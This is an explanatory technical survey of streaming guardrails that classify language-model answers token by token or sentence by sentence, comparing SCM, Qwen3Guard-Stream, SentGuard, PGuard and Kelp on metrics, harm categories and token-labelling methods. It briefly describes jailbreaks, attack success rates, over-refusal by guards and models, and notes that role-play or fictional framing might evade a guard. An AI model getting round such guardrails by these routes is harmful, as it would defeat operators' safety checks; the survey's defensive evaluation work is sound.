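# Streaming guardrails for language models and how well they detect jailbreaks

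## What is a streaming guardrail, and how is its accuracy measured?

A streaming guardrail is a classifier that checks a language model's answer while the model is still writing it, so that the system can cut the answer off once it turns harmful. Developers first train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, but this training does not always work, and people write jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give an answer its training or rules forbid) to defeat it. As Li, Sheng and colleagues observe in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), companies that offer language models therefore generally add a guardrail, or guard, which labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

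Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At step t, the model uses the prompt x and the earlier tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁ to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one as yₜ, before any later token exists. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. Chat products usually show each token as it arrives, because a long answer can take many seconds to complete.

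A guard that needs the finished answer is poorly suited to streaming. If the product shows tokens as they are generated, the user may read the whole harmful passage before the guard flags it and the product withdraws the text. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call this an "exposure window" in *Predict, Don't React*. If the product instead holds the answer back, the user has to wait until it has been fully generated and checked.

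### From finished texts to partial ones

The early guards for language models all worked on finished text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the Meta system that set the pattern for later ones. Operators could already borrow tools made for moderating online comments, such as Google's Perspective API, but none distinguished the user's words from the assistant's. Inan and colleagues thought judging the two should be separate tasks, since users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly supply them. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers, and the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them. The guard's instructions state which side of the conversation to judge. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as a score.

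On its own test set, Llama Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers. This measure summarizes a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds, and its maximum is 1. On ToxicChat, a public set of real users' prompts labeled under a different policy, Llama Guard scored 0.626, which was still better than the other tools the team tried.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested Llama Guard on plain prompts and on adversarial ones, which wrap a request in jailbreak tactics. Its F1 (a measure of accuracy defined below) was 70.5 out of 100 on the plain prompts but only 32.6 on the adversarial ones. Their own guard, WildGuard, scored 91.7 and 85.5, but it had an advantage because its training data came largely from the same process as the test. WildGuard also reports whether an answer is a refusal, which a harm label can't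 show. For example, if someone asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a needless refusal would both be labeled harmless.

A full-response guard can also be run on unfinished text. Alibaba's Qwen team did this for comparison in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), resubmitting the entire answer so far after every 32 new tokens. For a 320-token answer, the guard runs ten times and processes 1,760 tokens instead of 320, and the total grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. A guard built for streaming keeps its earlier computation and reads each token once.

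Accuracy also suffers when a guard trained only on complete answers has to judge partial ones. Li and colleagues point out that such a guard has learned to judge complete meanings, which half a sentence does not have. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran WildGuard on StreamSafe, their own test set, which includes models' reasoning as well as their final answers. WildGuard's F1 was 95.4 on the finished texts, but when it was run sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.15% of the safe texts at some point. On XSTest, a set built around harmless requests that look dangerous, the figure was only 5.71%, so the rate of false alarms depends a great deal on the text.

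### The streaming loop

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, write the procedure down compactly. At step t the guard f takes the prompt, the earlier tokens and the new token, and returns a pair:

(rₜ, aₜ) = f(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

Here rₜ is the verdict, safe or unsafe, and aₜ is the action, continue or block. If the action is "continue", the model writes yₜ₊₁ and the loop runs again; if it is "block", generation stops. At each step, the guard's only input is the prefix, which consists of the tokens up to and including yₜ.

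The simplest guardrails block an answer as soon as they judge it unsafe, but several systems apply another rule first. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team's streaming guard, flags an answer only after it judges two consecutive tokens unsafe. Li and colleagues let the operator choose k, the number of tokens that must be judged harmful before the answer is stopped. A lower k misses fewer harmful answers but raises more false alarms.

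Such rules matter because researchers usually count an answer as unsafe if the guard triggers at any time, a convention that *NExT-Guard* (2026) states for the streaming guards it compares. A long harmless answer thus gives the guard hundreds of chances to be wrong. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, acted on every flag, and made its errors independently, it would stop about 26% of harmless 300-token answers (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Real errors cluster around sensitive words, so the true share should be lower, but this clustering also makes a two-token rule less helpful than it would be if errors were independent. Yu and colleagues use the term streaming false-positive rate for the share of safe answers that a guard flags at any prefix.

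A guard can run at every token or less often. Yu and colleagues describe this choice as a schedule, a list of the steps at which the guard outputs a verdict. For an answer of T tokens, a token-level guard has the schedule 1, 2, …, T, and a full-response guard's schedule contains only T. A chunk-level guard runs at fixed intervals, such as every 32 tokens, and a sentence-level guard runs at the end of each sentence.

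SentGuard, the system of Yu and colleagues, checks text one sentence at a time and keeps a small buffer. While the model writes one sentence, the guard checks the text up to the end of the previous one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. This adds a short wait at the start. Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning, so checking them individually leads to frequent false positives. Their results support this only in part, because the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks each token, produced slightly fewer false positives than SentGuard on XSTest (3.80% against 4.62%) and WildGuardTest (4.00% against 4.49%).

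### External and native guards

Guards also differ in what they read. An external guard is a separate model that reads the text of the conversation. A native guard is a small classifier that reads the protected model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. Either kind can be a streaming or a full-response guard. *PGuard* (2026) classes Qwen3Guard-Stream as external even though it gives a verdict on every token, because an operator must run it as a second language model beside the first, which takes additional memory and computation.

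Native guards avoid most of that extra computation because the protected model computes its hidden states anyway, but they work only with the model whose states they were trained on. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) adds that they cannot screen a prompt before the protected model starts processing it, and that a company renting a closed model cannot use them because it has no access to the model's internals. Both papers promote their own guards (PGuard is native, COGNIT-Guard is standalone), but the drawbacks they list follow from how the guards are built and are hardly in dispute.

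*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticizes external guards more strongly, arguing that they have no access to what happens inside the model and that an attack has already succeeded by the time a filter checks the response. The second criticism applies to guards that wait for the finished response, but much less to external guards that check it as it is generated.

### Three measurements that share a name

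Papers use "jailbreak detection" for three different quantities. Prompt-side detection measures whether the guard flags the user's request, and response-side detection measures whether it flags the model's answer. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the whole system, as the share of attacks that still produce a harmful answer with all defences in place.

If the model refuses a jailbreak attempt, a prompt-side guard should still flag the prompt, but a response-side guard should let the refusal through because it contains nothing harmful. The attack success rate counts the attempt as a failure regardless of what either guard did.

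The claim that Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, "detects jailbreaks" could refer to either of its two classification heads (small output layers on top of a shared model). One head classifies the prompt, and the other classifies each token of the answer. Qwen3Guard has a harm category named "jailbreak", but uses it only for prompts and sorts answers by the harm they contain.

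A guardrail's results can change a great deal depending on what it reads. Wang and colleagues used the smallest full-response version of Qwen3Guard to guard GPT-4o and attacked the pair with harmful requests rewritten by four jailbreak methods. On average, 55.70% of the attacks succeeded when the guard read only the prompts, compared with 30.27% when it read each prompt together with the finished answer. For one of the four methods, though, the rate rose from 68.79% to 73.25%, so there is no fixed way to convert one measurement into the other.

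### The metrics, in one worked example

Suppose a tester gives a prompt-side guard 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks and 900 are harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags: 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 80 of 125, or 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

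F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two, so a guard that flags everything in a mixed test set will not get a good F1. In the example, flagging everything would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. Papers often report F1 multiplied by 100.

Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision and F1 depend on how common jailbreaks are in the test set. If the same guard were run on 100,000 prompts, 100 of them jailbreaks, it would still catch 80 jailbreaks but also flag 4,995 harmless prompts. Precision would fall to 0.016 and F1 to 0.03. Testers choose the proportion of attacks in a test set, and it may be very different from the proportion in real traffic.

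At the other extreme are test sets that contain only unsafe items. Every flag is then correct, precision is 1 by construction, and the formula shrinks to

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall).

The same guard, with recall 0.80, now scores 0.89 instead of 0.71, and a guard that flags every input scores a perfect 1.

Test sets with no safe items are common. Two of the five public prompt sets used by Rao and colleagues contain only harmful prompts: SimpleSafetyTests, with 100, and HarmBench, with 239. Later guards report results on the same two sets and average them with the rest. F1 can make a guard's performance on these sets look better than it is. Llama Guard's F1 of 67.2 on the HarmBench prompts works out to 121 of 239 flagged, so it missed about half.

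The F1 formula also shrinks differences between high scores. Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard, their streaming guard, with Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 answers, all of them unsafe. StreamGuard had a recall of 95.1% and an F1 of 97.5, while Qwen3Guard-Stream had a recall of 92.1% and an F1 of 95.9. A gap of 3 points in recall became one of 1.6 points in F1. The miss rates, 4.9% and 7.9%, show the difference much more clearly. Because the set contains no harmless answers, it can't be used to measure how often either guard would have stopped one. Recall also counts an answer as caught however late the guard fires, so streaming guards need separate measures of timing.

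The attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the guard and the protected model, which refuses some attacks itself. Suppose 100 attacks reach a model that refuses 60 and gives harmful answers to the other 40, and a response-side guard stops 30 of those answers. Ten attacks get through, so the ASR is 10%, while the guard's recall on harmful answers is 30 of 40, or 75%. If the model refused 90 attacks instead and the guard's recall stayed the same, the ASR would fall to 2.5%, entirely because of the model.

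Rao and colleagues sent 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts to two versions of an open model, Tulu 2, and had various guards screen both prompts and answers. The ordinary version had an ASR of 79.8% with no guard. WildGuard cut this to 2.4%, but Llama Guard 2, the successor to Llama Guard, cut it only to 53.1%. The other version, which had extra safety training, had an ASR of 2.3% with no guard, 0.7% with WildGuard and 1.9% with Llama Guard 2. Anyone who saw only the results for the safety-trained version would find the two guards about a percentage point apart, and might well take the 1.9% as evidence that Llama Guard 2 is a good guard.

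The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests or answers that the system blocks. For a whole system, it includes refusals by the model itself. If the guard in the worked example blocks 45 of the 900 harmless prompts and the model declines another 27, the guard's false-positive rate is 5% and the system's over-refusal rate is 8%. In the test by Rao and colleagues, the stricter version of Aegis-Guard, another guard of that period, cut the ordinary model's ASR from 79.8% to 12.4%, a much larger reduction than with Llama Guard 2. With Aegis-Guard in place, the system refused 16.0% of 250 harmless prompts, none of which the model had refused on its own.

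## What do the existing systems claim to detect?

Most published streaming guards check the answer for harmful text, and few have a label for jailbreaks. The table compares five of them. Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), and Yu and colleagues built SentGuard. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, *PGuard* and *Kelp* (2025) each describe the guard named in the title. Kelp is a small add-on that gives every token a risk score.

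| System | Date | Developers | Type | Gives a verdict | What it labels | Content it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | June 2025 | Chinese Academy of Sciences and others | External | At every token | Answers, as harmful or benign | Text |
| Kelp | October 2025 | Xiaodan Li and colleagues | Native | At every token | Answers, with a risk score | Text and images |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | October 2025 | Alibaba (Qwen team) | External | At every token | Prompts and answers, with three severity levels and a harm category | Text, in 119 languages and dialects |
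| SentGuard | 2026 | Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory | External | At every sentence | Answers, with three safety states and eight harm categories | Text |
| PGuard | 2026 | Alibaba (AAIG) | Native | At every token or at set intervals | Prompts and answers, with 29 harm categories | Text and images |

Papers disagree on whether SCM reuses the protected model's hidden states. Li and colleagues present it as an external guardrail, and *PGuard* describes it as a separate 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that needs its own memory and compute. Yu and colleagues therefore appear to be mistaken in grouping it with Kelp and ShieldHead, another guard, as systems that reuse those hidden states.

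The five systems are also not fully independent of one another. Alibaba built two of them, four of Kelp's eight authors also worked on PGuard, and SCM and SentGuard are both Qwen models with further training.

Qwen3Guard-Stream is the easiest to check, because Alibaba released its weights under the Apache 2.0 license. It works best with models that split text into tokens the way Qwen3 does. For other models, Alibaba tells operators to convert the text to Qwen3's tokens first. The PGuard team plans to release its models and code, and Yu and colleagues promise to release their code, evaluation scripts and new annotations on publication.

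### Categories of harm

SCM has only two labels, harmful and benign. Li and colleagues labeled the answers in their dataset by a majority vote of Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, so "harmful" means roughly whatever at least two of the three would flag. An operator can't learn from SCM whether it stopped an answer for an insult or for weapon instructions.

Qwen3Guard sorts harmful answers into eight categories, some of which are broader or narrower than their names suggest. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines "violent" to include depictions of violence as well as instructions, and "unethical acts" to include hate speech, insults, defamation and extremism. "Politically sensitive topics" covers only deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures, so an accurate answer on a sensitive subject should pass.

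SentGuard uses the same eight categories with almost the same wording, but it can assign several to one answer. PGuard has 29 categories in nine groups, which its developers adapted from another guard, YuFeng-XGuard. The next table compares the two schemes, with the nearest PGuard categories in the last column.

| Subject | Qwen3Guard and SentGuard | PGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and weapons | Violent | Dangerous weapons; threats and intimidation; violent terrorist activities |
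| Other crime | Non-violent illegal acts | Drug crimes; property infringement; economic crimes; five cybersecurity categories |
| Sexual content | Sexual content or sexual acts | Pornographic contraband; abuse and exploitation of minors |
| Private information | Personally identifiable information | Personal privacy; commercial secrets |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Personal safety |
| Hate, insults and discrimination | Unethical acts | Abusive curses; defamation; cyberbullying; social ethics |
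| Political falsehoods | Politically sensitive topics | No direct equivalent |
| Copyright | Copyright violation | Part of economic crimes |
| Unqualified professional advice | No equivalent | Finance; medicine; law |
| Attempts to override the model | Jailbreak (Qwen3Guard only, for prompts) | No equivalent |

These differences affect test results. The Qwen team made a set of Chinese prompts on political topics, on which WildGuard had an F1 of 17.8 and the largest full-response Qwen3Guard, in its stricter setting, had 88.6. WildGuard's developers had not trained it to apply the Qwen team's political policy. Language can't explain much of the low score, because WildGuard reached 82.0 on a Chinese translation of its own test prompts. A low score on another team's test set may mean that a guard misses harm, or that its developers never meant it to flag that content.

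A guard can also work without a list of categories. According to *PGuard*, NExT-Guard picks out safety-related features inside the protected model and scores them token by token. The developers' choice of features then determines what counts as harm.

### Why answers have no jailbreak label

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines the "jailbreak" category as content that "explicitly attempts to override the model's system prompt or model conditioning" (the system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model). Qwen3Guard uses this label only for prompts, not answers, because a jailbreak is something a user does in a prompt.

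Even for prompts, counting "jailbreak" labels is an unreliable way to count jailbreaks. In Qwen's sample code for the model, the guard gives each prompt a severity level and only the most probable of the nine categories. If a jailbreak asks for help with stealing, the guard may label it "jailbreak" or "illegal acts", but it can't report both. A fair test of jailbreak detection therefore has to count every unsafe verdict, whatever the category.

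*PGuard* lists jailbreaks among the areas its 29 categories cover, but none of the categories describes an attempt to override a model. The word "jailbreaking" appears only in a cybersecurity category on unauthorized access, where it refers to devices. *PGuard* tests jailbreak detection by measuring whether the guard flags harmful requests written as jailbreaks under any category.

SentGuard goes furthest in separating the two sides. Its instructions tell it to judge only the response and to leave the user's query alone.

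A streaming guard that "catches a jailbreak" has usually detected the harmful text that the jailbreak produced. This helps against new attacks, because the guard doesn't need to recognize the technique if the answer is plainly harmful. But a jailbreak may succeed without producing anything in the harm categories. If a user gets a shop's assistant to ignore its instructions and write poems, for example, none of Qwen3Guard's eight answer categories would apply, even though the assistant has broken the operator's rules. Harm may also not be plain from the answer. The PGuard team warns that attacks can evade its guard if they leave too little trace in the model's internal states, and names deep role-play and fictional framing as possible examples.

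A guard without a jailbreak label can still use the prompt. SCM, Qwen3Guard-Stream and SentGuard all process the prompt before they classify the answer, and PGuard reads hidden states that depend on the prompt. A guard may therefore learn to treat a suspicious prompt as evidence that the answer is unsafe.

The dataset of Li and colleagues contains 18,768 answers to harmful prompts, and about a third of them (6,091) are benign. From these, SCM can learn that a model may respond safely to a harmful request. But only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers follow harmless prompts, so SCM's training includes very few cases in which an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer, as it would in a well-disguised jailbreak.

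### Severity levels, and strict and loose mode

Qwen3Guard has three severity levels. "Unsafe" means harmful in most settings, and "safe" means harmless in most settings. Content is "controversial" if whether it counts as harmful depends on the context or varies between applications. The operator or tester counts "controversial" content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

The Qwen team had few examples of the middle level, so it produced the label automatically, in a procedure that *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* sets out:

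1. The team split its training data into two equal halves, A and B.
2. It trained two classifiers on half A, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. One of the pair leaned toward calling borderline items unsafe, and the other toward calling them safe.
3. Both classifiers then labeled half B. Where they disagreed, the team marked the item "controversial".
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the procedure to label half A.

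The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct errors in the labels. The report contradicts itself about which classifier was the strict one. It first states that doubling the share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, then that the classifier with extra safe examples was the strict one. The procedure would work either way, because it needs only one stricter classifier and one more permissive one.

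An item is "controversial", then, if changing the training mix flips its label. This measures how close the item is to the classifier's decision boundary, which isn't quite the same as how much people or applications disagree about it. An ambiguous sentence could be close to the boundary even if everyone who understood it agreed that it was harmless.

The label captures some differences in policy between test sets. On prompts from Aegis, which has a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream has an F1 of 85.7 in strict mode and 75.5 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scores 74.0 in strict mode and 80.3 in loose mode. The Qwen team suggests that some test makers let borderline prompts through and trust the model to answer safely, while others want to block the prompts themselves.

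The choice of mode usually matters much less for answers, which streaming guards are built to check. On the report's seven English answer sets, the same guard's F1 differs by at most 1.5 points between modes. Chinese political content is an exception, with an F1 of 90.9 in strict mode and 70.5 in loose mode.

Yu and colleagues also use the terms strict and loose, but SentGuard's middle label, "uncertain", differs from "controversial". It marks a prefix that contains signs of risk but not yet enough evidence to call it unsafe. Later text may resolve the uncertainty, whereas a "controversial" answer may remain controversial even when complete. In SentGuard, strict mode can therefore stop an answer that would have turned out harmless a sentence later. Yu and colleagues used strict mode in their main streaming tests.

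It is also unclear how much SentGuard learned about the middle label, "uncertain". The paper's method for cutting answers into training prefixes marks each one safe or unsafe, and its statistics count "unsafe" and "uncertain" examples together.

PGuard has a threshold for each category instead of a middle level, and it flags a token when the probability of that category reaches the threshold. The team set these thresholds on held-out data, separately for prompts and answers and for text and images, and operators can change them. In *PGuard*, one version's thresholds for text answers run from 10% for legal advice to 99% for content that worsens psychological distress. A lower threshold makes the guard stricter, so an operator can be strict about one subject and lenient about another, which a single switch between strict and loose modes doesn't allow.

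### Reasoning, languages, images and specialist dangers

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before their final answer. If a product shows the trace to the user, a guard has to check it too, which is harder than checking the answer because traces are long and informal. Qwen3Guard and SentGuard both claim to cover reasoning traces. The Qwen team trained its guards partly on the output of open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and had people label a separate test set. On that set, the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard scored an F1 of 83.6 in strict mode, close to the full-response version's 84.0.

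Yu and colleagues removed the markers that separate the reasoning from the final answer before splitting SentGuard's training text into sentences, so SentGuard learned from the two as one continuous text. The PGuard team doesn't list reasoning traces among the areas its evaluation covers.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims support for 119 languages and dialects, but its multilingual tests covered only 40 languages for prompts and 17 for answers. Chinese and English make up almost half of the training data, and the team used machine translation to add 15 other languages. For the untested languages, the claim depends on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned. The tests give some support for this kind of transfer. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard scored 76.6 on English answers and averaged 74.3 on answers in the eight least-represented languages in the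 set.

Kelp and PGuard extend to models that take images. PGuard reads the protected model's hidden states after the model has combined the image with the text, so it needs no image classifier of its own. The images come from the user, and the answer PGuard monitors is still text. Yu and colleagues leave images, audio and video to future work and point out that speech has no clear sentence boundaries at which SentGuard could run.

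PGuard also claims to cover cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) dangers. Five of its categories deal with cybersecurity, including malicious code and phishing, and its "dangerous weapons" category lists CBRN agents and devices. Qwen3Guard and SentGuard have no separate category for either, and place hacking under non-violent illegal acts and weapon-making under violence.

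The evidence for PGuard's claim comes from 12 sets of prompts. The best version averaged an F1 of 0.833, but its scores ranged from 0.546 on one set of biology questions to 0.979 on a set about pharmacology. *PGuard* reports these results only for prompts, so they can't show whether the guard would stop a model partway through a dangerous answer on the same subjects.

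## How do guards trained on token labels work?

Training a guard to judge every token requires example answers in which each token has its own label. Most safety datasets have only one label per answer, and people often disagree when they label single tokens, as *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* notes. The developers of SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore produced their token labels automatically, but they used very different methods, so the two guards learned somewhat different tasks.

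### Why training on whole answers falls short

To measure the problem that SCM was built to solve, Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, to give one verdict on each complete answer, and then ran them on every prefix. The table gives the results as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Parameters | Ordinary classifier, complete answers | Same classifier, every prefix | SCM, every prefix |
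|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

In tests by Li and colleagues, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier stopped 36.82% of harmless answers when it read prefixes, compared with 6.71% when it read whole answers. It also caught more harmful answers on prefixes, 98.44% compared with 92.28%. The researchers had expected a different fault, that the classifier would stop harmful answers late.

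The true gap may be smaller than the one in the table. For each guard, Li and colleagues searched for the best score threshold, from 0.5 to 0.9, and the best number of flagged tokens needed to stop an answer, from 1 to 10. The two larger ordinary classifiers did best at the highest settings tested, 0.9 and 10 tokens, so even higher settings might have removed more false alarms. SCM's best settings were well inside the ranges, at a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 and four tokens.

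### How FineHarm got its token labels

SCM's training data is FineHarm, a set of 29,082 prompts with answers. Li and colleagues started from 43,628 answers. Most came from the dataset behind WildGuard, for which nine models had written them, and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 wrote the remaining 5,726, all of them harmful. Each answer already had a single label, harmful or benign. The team then worked down to tokens:

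1. A language model split each answer into sentences and labeled each sentence harmful or harmless.
2. The team discarded answers whose labels conflicted. It kept a harmful answer only if at least one sentence was harmful, and a benign answer only if none was.
3. In each harmful sentence, software identified the part of speech of every word. Nouns, verbs and adjectives received a harmful label, and function words such as "the" and "with" a harmless one.
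4. Every word in a harmless sentence received a harmless label.
5. Each token took the label of the word it belonged to.

If the language model marks "Open the door and take the money" as harmful, for example, the rule labels "open", "door", "take" and "money" as harmful, although none of them is harmful alone. Li and colleagues chose this rule because they thought harmful intent showed up much more in content words than in function words.

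The sentence labels are very useful for answers that mix harmful and harmless content. One FineHarm prompt asks for a sorted list of numbers, a poem about the ocean, steps for breaking into someone's email and a breakfast recipe. If the whole answer had a single harmful label, a guard would learn that the poem was harmful too. With sentence labels, only the email steps are labeled harmful. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 32.8% of the words have the harmful label. These words are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so a guard can't do well just by learning where harm usually occurs.

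Li and colleagues also tried two other ways of finding harmful words. In one, they compared how likely each token was under a safety-trained model and under its uncensored counterpart, and counted a large difference as a sign of harm. In the other, they asked GPT-4o-mini to make the answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and counted the deleted words as harmful. They checked the results by hand and found neither method reliable. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter SCM on each set of labels, macro F1 was 89.92 with the likelihood method, 92.76 with deletion and 97.91 with parts of speech. These scores measure verdicts on whole answers, so they show that the part-of-speech labels are useful for training but don't show whether the labels pick out the right words.

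Discarding conflicting answers removed only about 9% of the harmful answers but 45% of the benign ones, or 13,319 answers. Under the team's rule, these were benign answers in which the language model had marked at least one sentence. Its instructions were to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive", so many of the discarded answers may have been harmless discussions of unpleasant subjects. Others may have been harmful answers with the wrong original label. Harmless text that looks dangerous is hard for a guard to classify, and the test set probably contains little of it because the team took it from the same filtered data.

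### SCM's training and stopping rule

SCM is a Qwen2.5 model with two small scorers in place of its usual output layer. The token scorer takes the hidden state at each token i and gives cᵢ, the probability that the token is harmful. Since Qwen2.5 processes text from left to right, this score depends only on the prompt and the answer up to token i. The response scorer takes the hidden state at the last token, after the model has processed the whole answer, and gives a single probability, c_resp.

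Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Li and colleagues add up three parts:

L = α·L_token + (1 − α)·L_response + β·L_logic

L_token compares the token scores with the FineHarm token labels, and L_response compares c_resp with the label of the whole answer. The constants α and β weight the two parts. When the team set α to 0, which removes the token labels from training, SCM often raised false alarms. Values of α between about 0.2 and 0.6 worked much better.

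L_logic ties the two scorers together through a rule: if the whole answer is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be. Let c_max be the highest token score in the answer. The probability that the rule holds is then

P = 1 − c_resp × (1 − c_max),

and L_logic is −log P. In the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference, Li and colleagues add that this formula treats the two predictions as independent, which is an approximation, since both come from the same network.

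Suppose the response scorer gives an answer 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2. P is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the loss is about 1.27. If one token scores 0.95 instead, P rises to 0.955 and the loss falls to about 0.05. If the response scorer gives 0.1 and one token scores 0.95, P is 0.995 and the loss is almost zero. L_logic therefore penalizes SCM for missing harm but hardly at all for a false alarm on a token. Li and colleagues also state the reverse rule, that a benign answer should have no harmful tokens, but only L_token enforces it.

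The team's results mostly fit this reading. Without L_logic, the 7-billion-parameter SCM caught 92.36% of harmful answers instead of 97.19%, but let through 99.26% of benign answers instead of 97.72%. The smallest model showed the same trade-off, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one did worse on both measures.

After training, the developers remove the response scorer, but the shared network keeps what it learned about complete answers. Li and colleagues argue that this helps the token scorer account for text that the protected model has not written yet.

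In use, SCM stops an answer at the first token i for which

(number of tokens j ≤ i with cⱼ ≥ θ) ≥ k,

where θ is the score threshold and k is the limit that the operator sets. The harmful tokens need not be next to each other and the count never goes back to zero, so a long harmless answer can be stopped by a few mistakes hundreds of words apart. As Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, precision on harmful answers rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They used k = 4 for the main results.

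### What SCM's scores mean

With these settings, all three sizes of SCM had a macro F1 above 95, and two came within 0.3 points of the ordinary classifier reading complete answers. The 7-billion-parameter SCM beat its counterpart by 4.7 points, but that counterpart was unusually weak, given that the 1.5-billion-parameter classifier scored 98.19 with the same training data. The lead is probably due more to a poorly trained baseline than to any benefit from reading less of the answer.

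Li and colleagues also ran some existing moderation tools on the complete answers. Llama Guard 3 had a macro F1 of 90.79. OpenAI's moderation service had 76.51, letting through nearly every benign answer but catching only 52.53% of the harmful ones. SCM had a considerable advantage because its test answers came from the same process as its training answers, while neither tool had been trained on FineHarm. On three public sets of answers, *NExT-Guard* reports an average F1 of 74.5 for the largest SCM, compared with 97.16 for harmful answers in FineHarm.

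SCM stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. It caught about half of them within the first 10% of the text and over 80% within the first 30%. A harmful answer in FineHarm has around 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. How early SCM stops an answer depends on the dataset. Nearly half the sentences in FineHarm's harmful answers are harmful, and harmful words occur throughout, so SCM can usually find harm near the start. It would take longer to stop an answer that opened with a page of harmless text. The 18% average also doesn't show whether the user could have read something dangerous before SCM stopped the answer.

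### The two heads of Qwen3Guard-Stream

Qwen3Guard-Stream starts from a Qwen3 language model. The model turns the conversation into a final-layer hidden state h at each token, and the prompt head and the answer head both read that vector. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the calculation, here with simpler symbols:

| Step | Prompt head | Answer head |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the vector | xₚ = LayerNorm(Aₚ h) | xᵣ = LayerNorm(Aᵣ h) |
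| Severity level | softmax(Bₚ xₚ) | softmax(Bᵣ xᵣ) |
| Harm category | softmax(Cₚ xₚ) | softmax(Cᵣ xᵣ) |

A, B and C are matrices of numbers that the model learns in training. LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard range, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For each token of an answer, the guard computes one set of probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe, and another for the harm categories. The report's formula for an answer's category uses the prompt head's matrices. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text describes the two paths as independent and lists separate matrices for each.

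The prompt head learns from a single position, the marker that ends the user's turn, where the model has read the whole prompt. The answer head learns from every token, and its loss is the average over the T tokens of the answer:

L_answer = (1/T) × Σ (L_severity + L_category)

The category part counts only at tokens whose correct label is unsafe or controversial, since a safe token has no harm category to predict.

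### Finding the token where an answer becomes unsafe

The Qwen team already had many answers with one label each. To turn those into token labels, it looked for the exact token at which each unsafe or controversial answer crossed the line. It took the idea from research on mathematical reasoning, in which developers train models to score the separate steps of a solution. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* sets out the procedure:

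1. Cut the answer after token i, which leaves a prefix.
2. Have several language models continue the prefix to the end, many times over. Each continuation is a rollout.
3. Give each completed answer to the full-response Qwen3Guard. If it judges at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, token i passes the rollout test. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.
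4. Show the prefix alone to a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with the instruction to judge only what is already there and not guess what comes next.
5. Find the first token that passes the rollout test and whose prefix the larger model also judges unsafe. This is the boundary token.
6. Label every token before the boundary safe. Give the boundary token and everything after it the original label of the answer, unsafe or controversial.

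Suppose someone asks how to get a neighbor to stop playing the drums at night, and the answer is "Talk to him first. If that fails, slash his tires. Good luck!" The table shows this example with invented numbers. It assumes 20 rollouts per prefix, so the rollout test requires at least 17 of the 20.

| The prefix ends with | Rollouts judged unsafe or controversial | Larger model's verdict on the prefix | Token label |
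|---|---|---|---|
| "Talk to him first." | 1 | Not needed | Safe |
| "If that fails," | 5 | Not needed | Safe |
| "slash" | 18 | Safe | Safe |
| "his" | 19 | Safe | Safe |
| "tires" | 20 | Unsafe | Unsafe (boundary) |
| "Good luck!" | Not needed | Not needed | Unsafe |

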